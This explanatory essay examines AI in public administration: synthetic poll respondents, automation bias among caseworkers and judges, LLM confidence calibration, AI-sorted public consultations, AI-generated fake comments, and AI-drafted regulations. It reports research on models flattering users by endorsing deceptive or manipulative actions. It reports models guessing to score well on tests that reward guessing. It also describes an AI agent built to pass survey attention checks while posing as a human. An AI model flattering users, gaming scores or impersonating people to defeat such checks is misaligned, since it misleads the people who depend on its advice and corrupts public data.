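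Groups that already have trouble being heard may lose the most if AI stands in for citizens. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) describes an earlier test in Singapore, in which synthetic answers were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian profiles and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44. In Pew's surveys, the average error was 15.1 points for Black adults and 12.5 for white adults.

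Defenders can fairly reply that human polls fail too. Elections offer a check that doesn't depend on another survey, and Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared both methods with the results of 14 races. On an average that gives large misses extra weight, synthetic data missed the margin between the two main candidates by 8.3 points, while polling averages from the same day missed it by 6.4. Human polls were more accurate, but not by much, and 14 races is a small sample. Gong and colleagues add that many local governments can't afford any survey. In such a town, a model's estimate might be better than the mayor's guess, as long as the council treats it as a forecast and checks it before spending money.

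Official statisticians are at least interested in AI for surveys. A US Census Bureau employee is one of the 13 people who wrote *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) for the American pollsters' association. This doesn't establish that any government bases policy on synthetic respondents.

### AI agents that pose as survey takers

A ministry that tries to survey real people may still get answers generated by AI. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that took online surveys as if it were a person. It kept to an invented biography, took a plausible time to read each question and made occasional typing mistakes. It passed 99.8% of the attention checks that researchers use to catch careless or automated participants. Westwood calculated that adding between 10 and 52 such responses, at about five cents each, would have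 changed which candidate led in seven national polls before the 2024 American election.

Many polls are close enough that a few false answers can change which side leads. If 1,000 people split 510 to 490 on the rent formula, 21 false answers for the losing side put it ahead. A landlords' association could easily afford to buy them. Westwood showed that such an attack is possible but did not measure how often anyone carries one out.

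Most people who cheat on online surveys probably do it for the money. Many of these surveys are "opt-in", meaning anyone can sign up and be paid for each one they complete. Pew Research Center calculates that someone with five AI accounts, each completing 200 surveys a day at $1 apiece, could earn $30,000 a month. Members of Pew's own panel join by invitation, have one account each and get about two surveys a month, so a cheat would earn around $22 a month. Removing suspicious participants afterwards generally improves the data, but Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) found no single method that reliably solves the problem.

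False participants also undermine the correction described above, because a ministry that adjusts its model with answers from bots is not using tenants' opinions to correct it. A housing ministry can guard against this better than most pollsters because it knows who receives the benefit. It can draw 2,000 names at random and send each tenant a single-use code by post. A tenant could still have a chatbot fill in her form, but she could not use her code to answer for anyone else in the sample.

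## Experiments with officials who receive AI advice

A ministry that knows what tenants think still has to decide each tenant's claim. The caseworker who decides it reads the file along with a risk score or a written recommendation. Governments often reassure the public that a person makes the final decision, but this protects the tenant only if that person notices when the advice is wrong.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. A caseworker shows this bias if she stops a payment because of a high risk score even though the payslips in the file are in order, or if she misses an obviously forged payslip because the software didn't flag it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than one's own judgment. In selective adherence, an official follows advice that fits her existing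 beliefs and ignores advice that doesn't.

### Dutch civil servants and police officers

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for both automation bias and selective adherence in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants assessed teachers with the help of performance predictions that contradicted other evidence they had. Some were told that the predictions came from an algorithm, others that they came from human experts. If people trusted machines too much, they should have followed the algorithm more often than the experts.

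| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm more than human experts? | Followed advice more when it matched an ethnic stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 | No | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

In the second experiment, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. They did this whether the advice came from the experts or the algorithm, so the bias had little to do with machines. Even a neutral algorithm can't guarantee neutral decisions, because the people using it choose when to follow its advice.

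The civil servants in the third experiment showed no such pattern. They took part shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to check childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert. This is plausible, but nobody had tested these civil servants before the scandal, so they may always have been more careful than the public.

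The comparison with human experts shows whether people trust a machine more than they trust an expert, but not whether they catch bad advice, since they could follow a wrong algorithm and a wrong expert equally often.

Police officers in the same country did show a form of selective adherence. In *‘Just like I thought’*, researchers gave Dutch officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust. An experienced officer may therefore reject a faulty recommendation, but he won't change his mind in response to a correct one when his own intuition is wrong.

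### When people with a score do worse than the score

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen, then both at Harvard, measured how well people use advice. They first built a risk score from the records of 47,141 American defendants whom courts had released before trial. The score estimated each person's chance of being arrested again or missing a court date. Its accuracy was modest, about the same as that of the scores used in American courts. Given one defendant who broke the terms of release and one who didn't, it would rate the first as riskier about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

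The researchers then recruited 554 people online. Each read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated their risk, and a randomly chosen group also saw the score. To measure how far the score moved people, Green and Chen calculated

influence = (estimate with score − estimate without score) / (score − estimate without score)

Suppose people who don't see the score estimate a defendant's risk at 30%, and people who see a score of 50% estimate it at 40%. The score's influence is the 10-point difference between the two estimates divided by the 20-point difference between the score and the first estimate, or 0.5. An influence of 0 means that people ignored the score, and 1 means that they copied it.

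Participants who saw the score made less accurate predictions than the score did. They couldn't tell how accurate the score was, and the more confident they felt about their own performance, the worse they tended to do. When the score indicated a higher risk, it influenced them 25.9% more strongly if the defendant was Black. They were also 36.4% more likely to predict a higher risk than the score did for Black defendants.

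A second experiment examined how people act on a prediction. Two caseworkers may both believe that a claim has a 20% chance of being wrong, and one may pay it while the other refuses because they weigh a possible overpayment against a family's need for rent money differently. How to weigh the two is a question of policy. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, had 2,140 people make simulated decisions about pretrial release and government loans for home improvements. They measured both the risk each participant perceived and the decision they made.

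The risk scores made people's predictions more accurate, but also changed how they weighed risk. In the loan task, participants became more cautious at every level of perceived risk, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. In the pretrial task, they reacted more strongly to increases in risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. The effect on detention is small, but the effect on aid would matter a great deal in a benefit office, because installing the software would tighten the ministry's policy without a vote or a decision to do so.

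Green and Chen acknowledge that members of the public aren't trained officials, but say that judges and financial professionals have many of the same biases. They also cite an earlier experiment in which 340 judges passed simulated sentences. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one.

### Advice in fluent prose

Older software gave a caseworker a number, while an LLM gives her several paragraphs of reasons. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that such fluent explanations make the advice seem more credible. Unlike a bare score, stated reasons can be checked against the file, but only if the caseworker has the time and knowledge.

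The experiments on Dutch officials and Green and Chen's participants used older kinds of system. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested an LLM in a small medical trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four doctors who had taken a course on using AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who received correct advice. Although they were free to ignore the advice, they failed to correct many of the errors.

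The trial shows that neither expertise nor a course on AI is enough for someone to catch flawed advice reliably. It can't show whether the doctors with flawed advice would have done better alone, because every doctor received advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but says its size and persistence seem to depend on the task, the interface and whether users have to answer for the result. A benefit office can therefore expect some automation bias from its staff, but it can't use the doctors' results to estimate how much.

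### How sure the system is, and how sure it sounds

A caseworker who can't check every recommendation needs to know which ones to doubt. Calibration is how closely an AI system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If its stated confidence is 90% for each of 100 benefit decisions and it gets 70 right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If its stated confidence were 70%, it would make the same number of mistakes, but caseworkers would know to expect 30.

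Researchers often sort answers into groups by stated confidence and average the differences:

calibration error = sum of (share of answers in group × |confidence − accuracy|)

Suppose the system also makes 100 decisions, is 60% sure of each, and gets 60 right. Its calibration error over all 200 decisions is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0, or 10 points. The vertical bars mean that overconfidence and underconfidence count the same, although only overconfidence is likely to make a caseworker careless.

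The probability an LLM assigns to its chosen answer is a measure of its confidence, but users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well the text conveys this confidence. They showed 301 people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the models' confidence was higher for the right one in about 75% to 78% of cases. Readers were more confident in the right one in only about 60% of cases, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

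People generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long ones typically had 115 words and the short ones 34. Readers trusted the long explanations more but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An official who doubts an answer and asks for a fuller explanation may therefore lose her doubts without being any better able to judge whether the answer is right.

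Readers did respond to plain words such as "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the answers whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were much better at judging the model's accuracy. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Most of them lacked the specialist knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they disagreed with the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. A warning helps a caseworker only if they can check the answer, for example by ringing the employer or reading the tenancy agreement.

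These models are old, and some of their successors admit ignorance more often. In *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI compared two of its models on short factual questions:

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |

On a test that counts only right answers, o4-mini scored slightly higher than the other model. But when it gave an answer, it was right about a quarter of the time, compared with nearly half for the other model. OpenAI explains that most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model gains from guessing even when it has a 5% chance of being right. A benefit office that chose its supplier on accuracy alone could also reward guessing. The figures show how much two systems of similar accuracy can differ, but not how today's systems perform, because OpenAI has since replaced both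 models. The questions were also deliberately hard, so a ministry should test any system it is considering on its own files.

### Flattery

Overconfidence is worse when the system confidently affirms whatever its user already thinks. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models then in use and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating somebody. People who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model came away more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the flattering answers as better, which gives developers a commercial reason to leave some flattery in.

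This result concerns personal quarrels rather than benefit claims, and a model may flatter less when the answer is in a document. Even so, it suggests a problem for officials like the Dutch police, who accepted advice when it confirmed their intuition. If a caseworker writes "I think this claim is fraudulent, please review it" and the model tends to agree, she gets the kind of advice that people follow most readily. The file then appears to contain two opinions when it contains only one. She can lower the risk by leaving her own view out of the request.

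### Whether human review makes bad systems look safe

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) used evidence on how people handle advice to argue against a popular kind of law. Green started with 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight. They take three approaches. Some restrict decisions that software makes entirely alone, but an agency can get around this by having somebody click "approve". Others stress that officials remain free to overrule the software. Seven go further and demand "meaningful" oversight, but none defines it precisely.

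His first objection is that people can't do what these policies require. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition thought its matches were correct three times as often as they were. In his view, American judges make the opposite mistake by often overruling recommendations to release defendants. According to Green and Chen's first paper, a risk assessment in Kentucky recommended release without bail for 90% of defendants. The share actually released without bail rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its old level.

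From this he draws his second and more serious objection, that a promise of human review makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. When the system makes a mistake, the agency and its supplier can then blame the official who failed to catch it, who becomes the moral crumple zone that Elish described. A minister might hesitate to buy software that wrongly stops one payment in ten, but she may buy it if her staff assure her that a caseworker looks at every case, even if the caseworkers miss most of the errors.

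The Kentucky figures support the first objection less well than Green suggests. They show that judges ignored the tool, but whether the judges were wrong to do so depends on how a court should weigh a defendant's freedom against the risk of another crime, which a score cannot settle. The judges' behavior is harder to excuse in several other studies he cites, where they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

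The best evidence against Green's argument comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where staff on a child protection hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Software gives them a score for the risk that the child will later have to be removed from home. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined the decisions from this period and found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from some recommendations. Green mentions this finding, but he also cites many more studies in which people did badly.

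A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, also gives his theory less support than it would predict. Researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see a risk assessment before deciding between cash bail and release on a signature. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) found in preliminary data that the assessment had little overall effect on the decisions. According to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), the judge went against it in slightly more than 30% of cases. The recommendations didn't clearly make the judge's decisions more accurate, which gives a county little reason to pay for the software. The judge generally did better than the recommendations would have done alone, which is a good reason to keep a judge. That comparison is the least certain of these findings, because no defendant in the trial had their bail set by the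 software alone, but it is the reverse of what Green and Chen found among online participants.

### Conditions under which reviewers do better

The hotline staff could compare the score with other information about the family, whereas Steyvers's participants had only the model's explanation and their own general knowledge. This is the most convincing explanation for the difference, although none of these experiments deliberately varied what information people had. It suggests that a caseworker who reads an LLM's summary instead of the file has no way to notice that the summary is wrong.

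*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reviews studies which found that time pressure and complicated tasks may make people rely too much on automated advice, while having to justify themselves to others makes them rely on it less. An office that gives staff four minutes per claim shouldn't expect much from their review. Any requirement to justify decisions has to cover following the software as well as overruling it, because an official who must write a page only when she overrules it has a strong reason to follow it.

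Staff can correct a recommendation only if they are free to disagree with it, but the doctors showed that this freedom is not enough. A high rate of disagreement does not show that review works either, although some official guidance treats decisions as fully automated if staff agree with the software too often. If the software is right in 98 of 100 cases, a caseworker who overrules it in 30 of them must be wrong at least 28 times. An office learns more from checking how many of the overruled recommendations were wrong than from counting how often staff disagree.

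Caseworkers don't use every score in the same way either. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied verbatim transcripts of child welfare workers' discussions and found that the workers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to the extremes. A fault that slightly changes a middling score may therefore do little harm, while one that produces false extremes could affect many families. An experiment that reports only people's average trust in scores would miss this difference.

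### From an online task to a working ministry

Green and Chen's first participants took about 20 minutes and earned $3.54 on average. A completely wrong prediction cost them eight cents. If a caseworker wrongly stops a payment, a family can lose its home and she can face an appeal, which may make her more careful. But she may also fear a scandal over fraud more than a complaint from a tenant, and lean towards refusing payments. It's hard to guess which effect is stronger, so a ministry can't assume that its own staff would do better than people on the internet.

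Short experiments also include an unrealistically high share of AI mistakes. The doctors who received flawed advice were given wrong advice in half of their cases, whereas a caseworker may see one error in fifty. At that rate, like the official in the earlier example who stops checking, she may find that checking is no longer worth the effort. A half-hour experiment can't detect this, or the loss of skill after three years of approving drafts. It also can't show what she would learn from experience, such as that the software regularly misreads one large employer's payslips, or whether her colleagues would point this out.

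Green would keep human review, but he proposes that an agency first justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned review works, and submit this to the public for approval. That would be a lot of work for a small council with a modest chatbot, but Green intends it for high-stakes decisions. A large benefit office could collect the evidence much as Dane County did. It could withhold the software's advice in a random half of cases, have experienced staff recheck a sample from both halves without knowing which cases had the advice, and count the wrong decisions in each. It would have to repeat the trial from time to time, because caseworkers' habits change and suppliers replace their models.

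## Observation: AI in public consultations

Software that sorts the replies to a public consultation can affect more people than software that advises a caseworker on one tenant at a time, because the consultation can change the rule for every tenant. Before a housing ministry changes its benefit formula, it usually publishes the plan and invites anyone to comment. Since the 1980s, English courts have required officials to consult while they can still change the plan, give people enough information and time to reply, and conscientiously consider the replies.

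Replies to a consultation give a ministry only a rough idea of how many people dislike its plan, because people choose whether to reply. Officials can also learn something they didn't know from the replies, and a single letter may be enough for that.

### How Consult turns replies into counts

The British government holds around 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses, according to Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). The Incubator is a government team that builds AI tools, and Consult is its tool for this job. An official transparency record, DSIT's *Consult*, published by the science and technology ministry in May 2025, describes how it worked with OpenAI's GPT-4o. With the officials' part added, the steps are:

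1. An LLM judges whether each written answer agrees or disagrees with the proposal.
2. It goes through the answers in batches and lists the topics in each batch.
3. It merges similar topics and rewords them neutrally.
4. Officials add, edit or remove themes and approve the list.
5. The LLM goes through all the answers again and attaches the themes that fit each one.
6. A dashboard shows how often each theme occurs, and officials can open the original answers behind it.

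The themes are neutral, so "payment to landlords" covers answers from tenants who want it as well as those who dread it. A theme missing from the approved list can't be attached to any answer, however many people raised it.

### The water review

The UK government's best-known example of AI in a public consultation is the Independent Water Commission's 2025 review of how England and Wales regulate water companies. The government press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that the AI tool Consult sorted over 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Those 22 hours come to about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts can only have checked a sample.

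The Independent Water Commission (2025) counted 50,114 responses, but this total is the number of people who took part, not the number of texts an AI had to interpret. Campaigns by four organisations brought in 48,345 of the responses, and 1,605 came through the official website. One campaign's 970 supporters sent the same template, and many questions in the other campaigns' surveys only required people to tick boxes, which ordinary software can count.

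Policy experts read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities individually. This is reasonable for technical evidence that doesn't fit a questionnaire. But if an angler used the web form to explain how a pumping station had failed, software would have sorted his answer first.

The press release also reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison gives Consult an advantage, because it could match either group when they disagreed. On a fairer measure in the same release, Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 for agreement with the two groups, and the groups scored 0.74 for agreement with each other, so Consult is still ahead but by much less.

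### How the government measured agreement

That fairer measure is the F1 score, which gives partial credit when two sets of themes overlap:

F1 = 2 × themes in both sets / (themes in the first set + themes in the second set)

Suppose Consult labels a tenant's answer "high rents" and "late payments", and a reviewer adds "damp". The score is 2 × 2 / (2 + 3), or 0.8. The evaluators average the scores of all answers, so each answer counts equally.

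| Test | Software compared with people | People compared with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Consult, water review | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Consult, disability benefits | 0.816 | 0.710 |
| Consult, campaign on disability benefits, first phase | 0.46 and 0.42 | about 0.48 |
| Consult, same campaign, second phase | about 0.86 | Not measured |
| Transport ministry's tool, people worked independently | 0.75 | Measured differently |
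| Transport ministry's tool, people corrected its answers | 0.93 | Measured differently |

In the largest test, 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers to a 2025 consultation on disability benefits. They left Consult's themes unchanged in 73% of the answers that only one person reviewed. When two people reviewed the same answer, their themes were identical 65% of the time. The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult was closer to the reviewers than they were to each other.

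The design of the test makes that result likely even if Consult is mediocre. Reviewers saw Consult's themes already ticked and changed them only if they thought it necessary. Suppose each of two reviewers changes a random 20% of the answers. Each will agree with Consult on 80% of them, but the two will agree with each other on only about 64%, because they mostly change different ones. Reviewers spent a median of 19 seconds per answer, which is enough for a short answer, but at that pace it is tempting to leave the ticks alone. The two reported percentages also come from separate phases, and policy experts gave further feedback on the themes in between.

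Consult did less well in an earlier, smaller test in which two policy advisers each labelled 600 answers by theme and a senior colleague decided the correct labels. DSIT reports that the AI matched the senior colleague's labels 62% of the time, compared with 70% to 73% for the advisers. The advisers agreed with each other only 62% of the time, and made procedural errors, such as skipping part of an answer, in almost 2.5% of cases.

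The transport ministry tested a similar tool, built on Google's Gemini models, in both ways. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports a score of 0.75 when people sorted the answers without seeing the tool's work, and 0.93 when they corrected it. It warns that seeing the tool's work may have influenced reviewers. The two tests used different consultations, which may explain part of the gap, but 0.75 is the safer guide to what the software can do alone.

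### What the software missed

The transport ministry also compared the tool's list of main themes with lists that people had made independently. The tool found 124 of their 165 themes (75%), but only 57% on the worst question. Half of the themes it proposed matched nothing on the human lists, which could mean that they had no basis in the replies or that people had overlooked them. These figures suggest that officials who use the tool are right to read a random sample of replies and correct the list before any counting starts, which takes between one and five hours per 100 replies.

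In the disability consultation, reviewers added 19,047 themes to answers and removed 6,498. Incubator for AI takes this as a sign that people include themes more readily than Consult does, but if a claimant did make the point a reviewer added, Consult had missed it. Reviewers also marked 4.5% of answers as making a real point that fitted none of the themes. Consult can't mark answers this way, so in normal use such an answer gets either no theme or a wrong one.

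Agreement was lowest on answers that reached the ministry through a campaign website. One question asked how losing Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a disability benefit, would affect the person's life. Across the three campaign questions, Consult's agreement score with each reviewer was below 0.5 in the first phase, and the reviewers agreed with each other only slightly more. In the second phase, Consult's score rose to about 0.86. The officials may have improved the themes between phases, or the reviewers may have made fewer changes. The low scores suggest that people's accounts of how they would cope are hard for both people and AI to sort into themes.

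### Thirty replies out of a thousand

Suppose the housing ministry consults on a plan to pay benefit directly to landlords, and to notify everyone named on a tenant's old claim when she moves. Of the 1,000 replies, 970 are a line or two opposing the payments to landlords. The other 30, which don't mention landlords, are long accounts from women who have left violent partners and who explain that the notice would reveal their new address.

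The dashboard shows that 97% oppose the plan. The minister expected opposition and goes ahead. She could have removed the danger by dropping one letter, without changing the rest of her plan, but the summary she read didn't mention it.

An accuracy test might not reveal the problem either. If the software labels all 970 short replies correctly and all 30 long ones wrongly, its average F1 score is still 0.97. In the disability evaluation, Incubator for AI checked whether Consult's errors changed the ranking of themes and found that themes moved by half a place on average. It left out themes found in fewer than 5% of answers, because small changes in a rare theme's count can move it many places. That is sensible for testing a ranking, but it means the test would have excluded a harm described in 200 of 5,000 answers.

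Reading a random sample of replies is good protection when there are only a thousand. An official who reads 100 has a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 30 accounts, though she must still recognise that it matters more than its frequency suggests. If the same 30 accounts are among 50,000 replies, her chance of seeing one falls to about 6%.

Software that looks for rare points could then do better than she can. The transport ministry's tool produces a separate list of "golden insights", points that only a few people raise but that could matter for policy. Officials approved final lists containing 749 of these, and the tool had found about 90% of them. But the officials had started from the tool's list, so we can't tell from this test how many rare points both missed. A better test would be to hide 30 invented accounts of a harm among real replies and count how many the tool finds.

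The Department for Transport advises its staff to write "a dominant view was" instead of giving exact percentages, because the people who reply to consultations don't represent the public. Its tool shows a margin of error for each count, but this covers only how the count might differ with another set of replies, not the chance that the software chose the wrong theme. The tiny margin of error on a large sample of simulated citizens can mislead in the same way.

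### Replies that nobody had time to read

Ministries with large consultations sometimes analyse only a sample of replies or pay a contractor, though critics often compare AI tools with an official who reads every letter carefully. According to Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, outside consultants cost up to £100,000 per consultation and the work takes months. A tenant whose reply falls outside the sample has no influence, whereas an AI tool at least processes it. If sorting becomes cheap, a ministry can also ask open questions instead of offering boxes to tick, and consult on smaller decisions. Transport officials found their tool useful even with fewer than 50 replies.

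People who write poorly may benefit too. In Consult's early tests, spelling and grammar mistakes had little effect on the themes it produced. In the disability consultation, its score was nearly the same for people who reported a health condition or disability (0.819) and those who didn't (0.815). The reviewers who supplied the standard for this comparison had already seen Consult's answers, so the comparison might miss a bias they shared with the software. Still, a tired human reader can also lose patience with a badly written letter, and ministries have rarely tested their staff for that.

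The OECD's 2025 paper *Tackling civic participation challenges with emerging technologies* similarly presents AI as a way to ease practical obstacles to taking part, such as the work of handling many contributions, but warns that it can also exclude or mislead people.

Better sorting of responses can't help with questions the government has already excluded. When the water review asked which outcome mattered most, 361 people chose "other" and explained why. The most common theme was nationalisation, in 19% of these answers, but The Rivers Trust's *Independent Water Commission* notes that the terms of reference had ruled it out. The commission therefore could not recommend it, even though the software could report the demand. The disability consultation likewise didn't ask about the government's plan to restrict who could get PIP. Ministers did respond to opposition to that plan, but Consult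 had no part in it. They dropped the plan on 1 July 2025, the day after the consultation closed, because their own MPs were about to rebel.

Consult's code is public, which is more than most suppliers offer, but outsiders also need the replies to check how a ministry sorted them and whether an important theme went missing. When a member of parliament asked about the water submissions, a minister answered in October 2025 that the commission had to decide whether to publish them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Independent Water Commission* (2025).

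In September 2026 the Incubator was testing Consult on a small number of live consultations and accepting no new ones, with a wider roll-out planned for 2027. Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation*, a summary of an earlier trial in Scotland, lists better detection of missing themes among the improvements Consult needed.

### Letters from people who never wrote them

A tool that counts themes gives campaigners a reason to send more text, which they were already doing before LLMs existed. In 2017 the American telecoms regulator received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign for repeal, funded by broadband companies, produced 8.5 million of them, many under the names of real people without their knowledge. A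 19-year-old student who opposed repeal submitted 7.7 million with simple software. The regulator repealed the rule, and three marketing companies later paid $4.4 million in penalties.

Many of those comments used the same sentences in different combinations, which helped investigators find them. An LLM can write a different comment each time. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early LLM to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change in Idaho to Medicaid, the public health insurance for poorer Americans. The government website accepted them, and they made up more than half of the 1,810 comments it received. Weiss then told officials what he had done and withdrew the comments. When he asked ordinary people to tell AI comments from human ones, they were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

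Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran a similar test on American state legislators. In 2020 they sent more than 7,000 of them about 32,000 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3. The legislators answered the AI emails only about two percentage points less often than the students' emails. The reply rate doesn't directly measure detection, because an office may reply to a letter it suspects. Neither study asked consultation officials to identify AI-written text. Today's models write much better than the ones in these studies, so officials who rely on style to spot AI will probably do worse.

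In a more recent case, the air quality agency for the Los Angeles region rejected limits on pollution from gas heaters in June 2025, by seven votes to five, after receiving more than 20,000 emails against them. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in 2026 that the emails had come through a company that sells AI-assisted campaigning. Agency staff had contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and at least three denied having written. Businesses were also lobbying against the limits, so the emails may not have changed any votes, but the margin was small enough that they could have affected the result.

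People also use AI to express views they really hold. In 2025 a British service called Objector began selling AI-written objections to planning applications for £45, far less than a planning consultant charges. A council might receive hundreds more objections to a block of flats, all of them sincere. Under the standard of authenticity, a submission counts if a real person holds the view it expresses, so a tenant with dyslexia who uses a chatbot to explain her rent arrears meets the standard. Software that rejected AI-written text would exclude her, while a lobbyist could evade it by paying someone to write the text.

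### One person, one reply

Officials could instead check who sends each reply. If they required proof of identity and accepted only one reply per citizen, a student with a script could no longer send millions. But people would lose their anonymity. A tenant might not criticise her landlord, or a water company's engineer his employer, if the ministry held their names and might have to release them. The ministry could reduce that risk by having a separate body confirm that each sender is a real person who hasn't replied before, and pass on only a random code. People without identity papers, a smartphone or a fixed address would still need another way to reply, such as a paper form or a desk at the library. Accepting replies only from citizens would also exclude foreign residents who rent flats and have to live with the result.

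Verification wouldn't stop a campaign from persuading 20,000 real people to send a letter that an LLM wrote for them. Many might sincerely agree with it, as people who sign a petition do. Officials can record such replies as support for one shared argument, roughly as the water commission did with its template letters.

A cheaper safeguard is to email a sample of the listed senders and ask whether they wrote the comments. In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, recommended that people whose names had been misused be able to have the comments removed or made anonymous. This helps only those who find out that their names were misused.

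How much protection a ministry needs against fake replies depends on how it uses the replies it receives. Fake replies can do great damage if the minister treats the count as a vote. They do less if officials look for facts and arguments, because a warning that a notice would reveal women's addresses, for example, is true or false no matter who sent it. The ministry could therefore accept anonymous replies as evidence but leave them out of its counts. Officials would still have to read them, and an LLM can produce plausible false warnings faster than officials can investigate them.

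## Observation: AI in drafting rules and government reports

Once officials have read the replies to a consultation, somebody has to write the final rule and the reasons for it. In the United States, the reasons are often much longer than the rule. The Administrative Procedure Act, a law of 1946, sets the usual steps. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, describes them roughly as follows:

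1. The agency publishes a proposal that explains what it intends to do.
2. Anyone may comment, and the agency has to consider the comments and respond to them.
3. The agency publishes the final rule with a legal and policy justification, which often brings the document to hundreds of pages.
4. Opponents can sue. A court can strike down a rule that breaks the constitution, goes beyond what Congress authorised, or is "arbitrary" or "capricious".

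The Department of Transportation (DOT) lost the best-known case about the last of these grounds. A 1977 rule required new cars to protect passengers automatically, with either airbags or self-fastening seat belts. The department repealed it in 1981, arguing that carmakers planned to install belts that owners could unhook. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned the repeal, partly because the department had never explained why it didn't require airbags instead. A year later the department issued a new rule requiring automatic protection.

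The court made the department consider airbags, an option it had ignored, but didn't require them. The court could do this only because the department had to publish its reasons. The case also established that an agency needs good reasons to repeal a rule as well as to make one.

Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, thinks an agency breaks this duty if its staff merely proofread what an LLM wrote. He calls the argument reasonable but untested.

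### The plan to draft transport rules with Gemini

In December 2025, more than 100 DOT employees watched a demonstration of the department's version of Gemini, Google's LLM. The presenter told them that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. One employee remembered him saying that most of the text that introduces and justifies a rule was "word salad" anyway. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, revealed the department's plan to draft regulations with Gemini in January 2026, using department records and interviews with six employees.

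A presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed keywords into an AI tool, which produced something that looked like a proposed rule. One employee said it seemed to lack the text that would become law.

At a meeting in January 2026, the department's top lawyer, Gregory Zerzan, set a target of 30 days to go from an idea to a draft ready for review by the White House office that checks regulations. He thought Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to write a first version. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes, and added that the department was "flooding the zone".

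DOT rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals. Some employees objected that writing these rules takes knowledge of the subject, the statutes and the case law, and that mistakes could kill people. Mike Horton, the department's acting head of AI until August 2025, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. Zerzan also called the department the first agency fully equipped to draft rules with AI, but two technology officials in the administration doubted this, and one attributed the claim to marketing.

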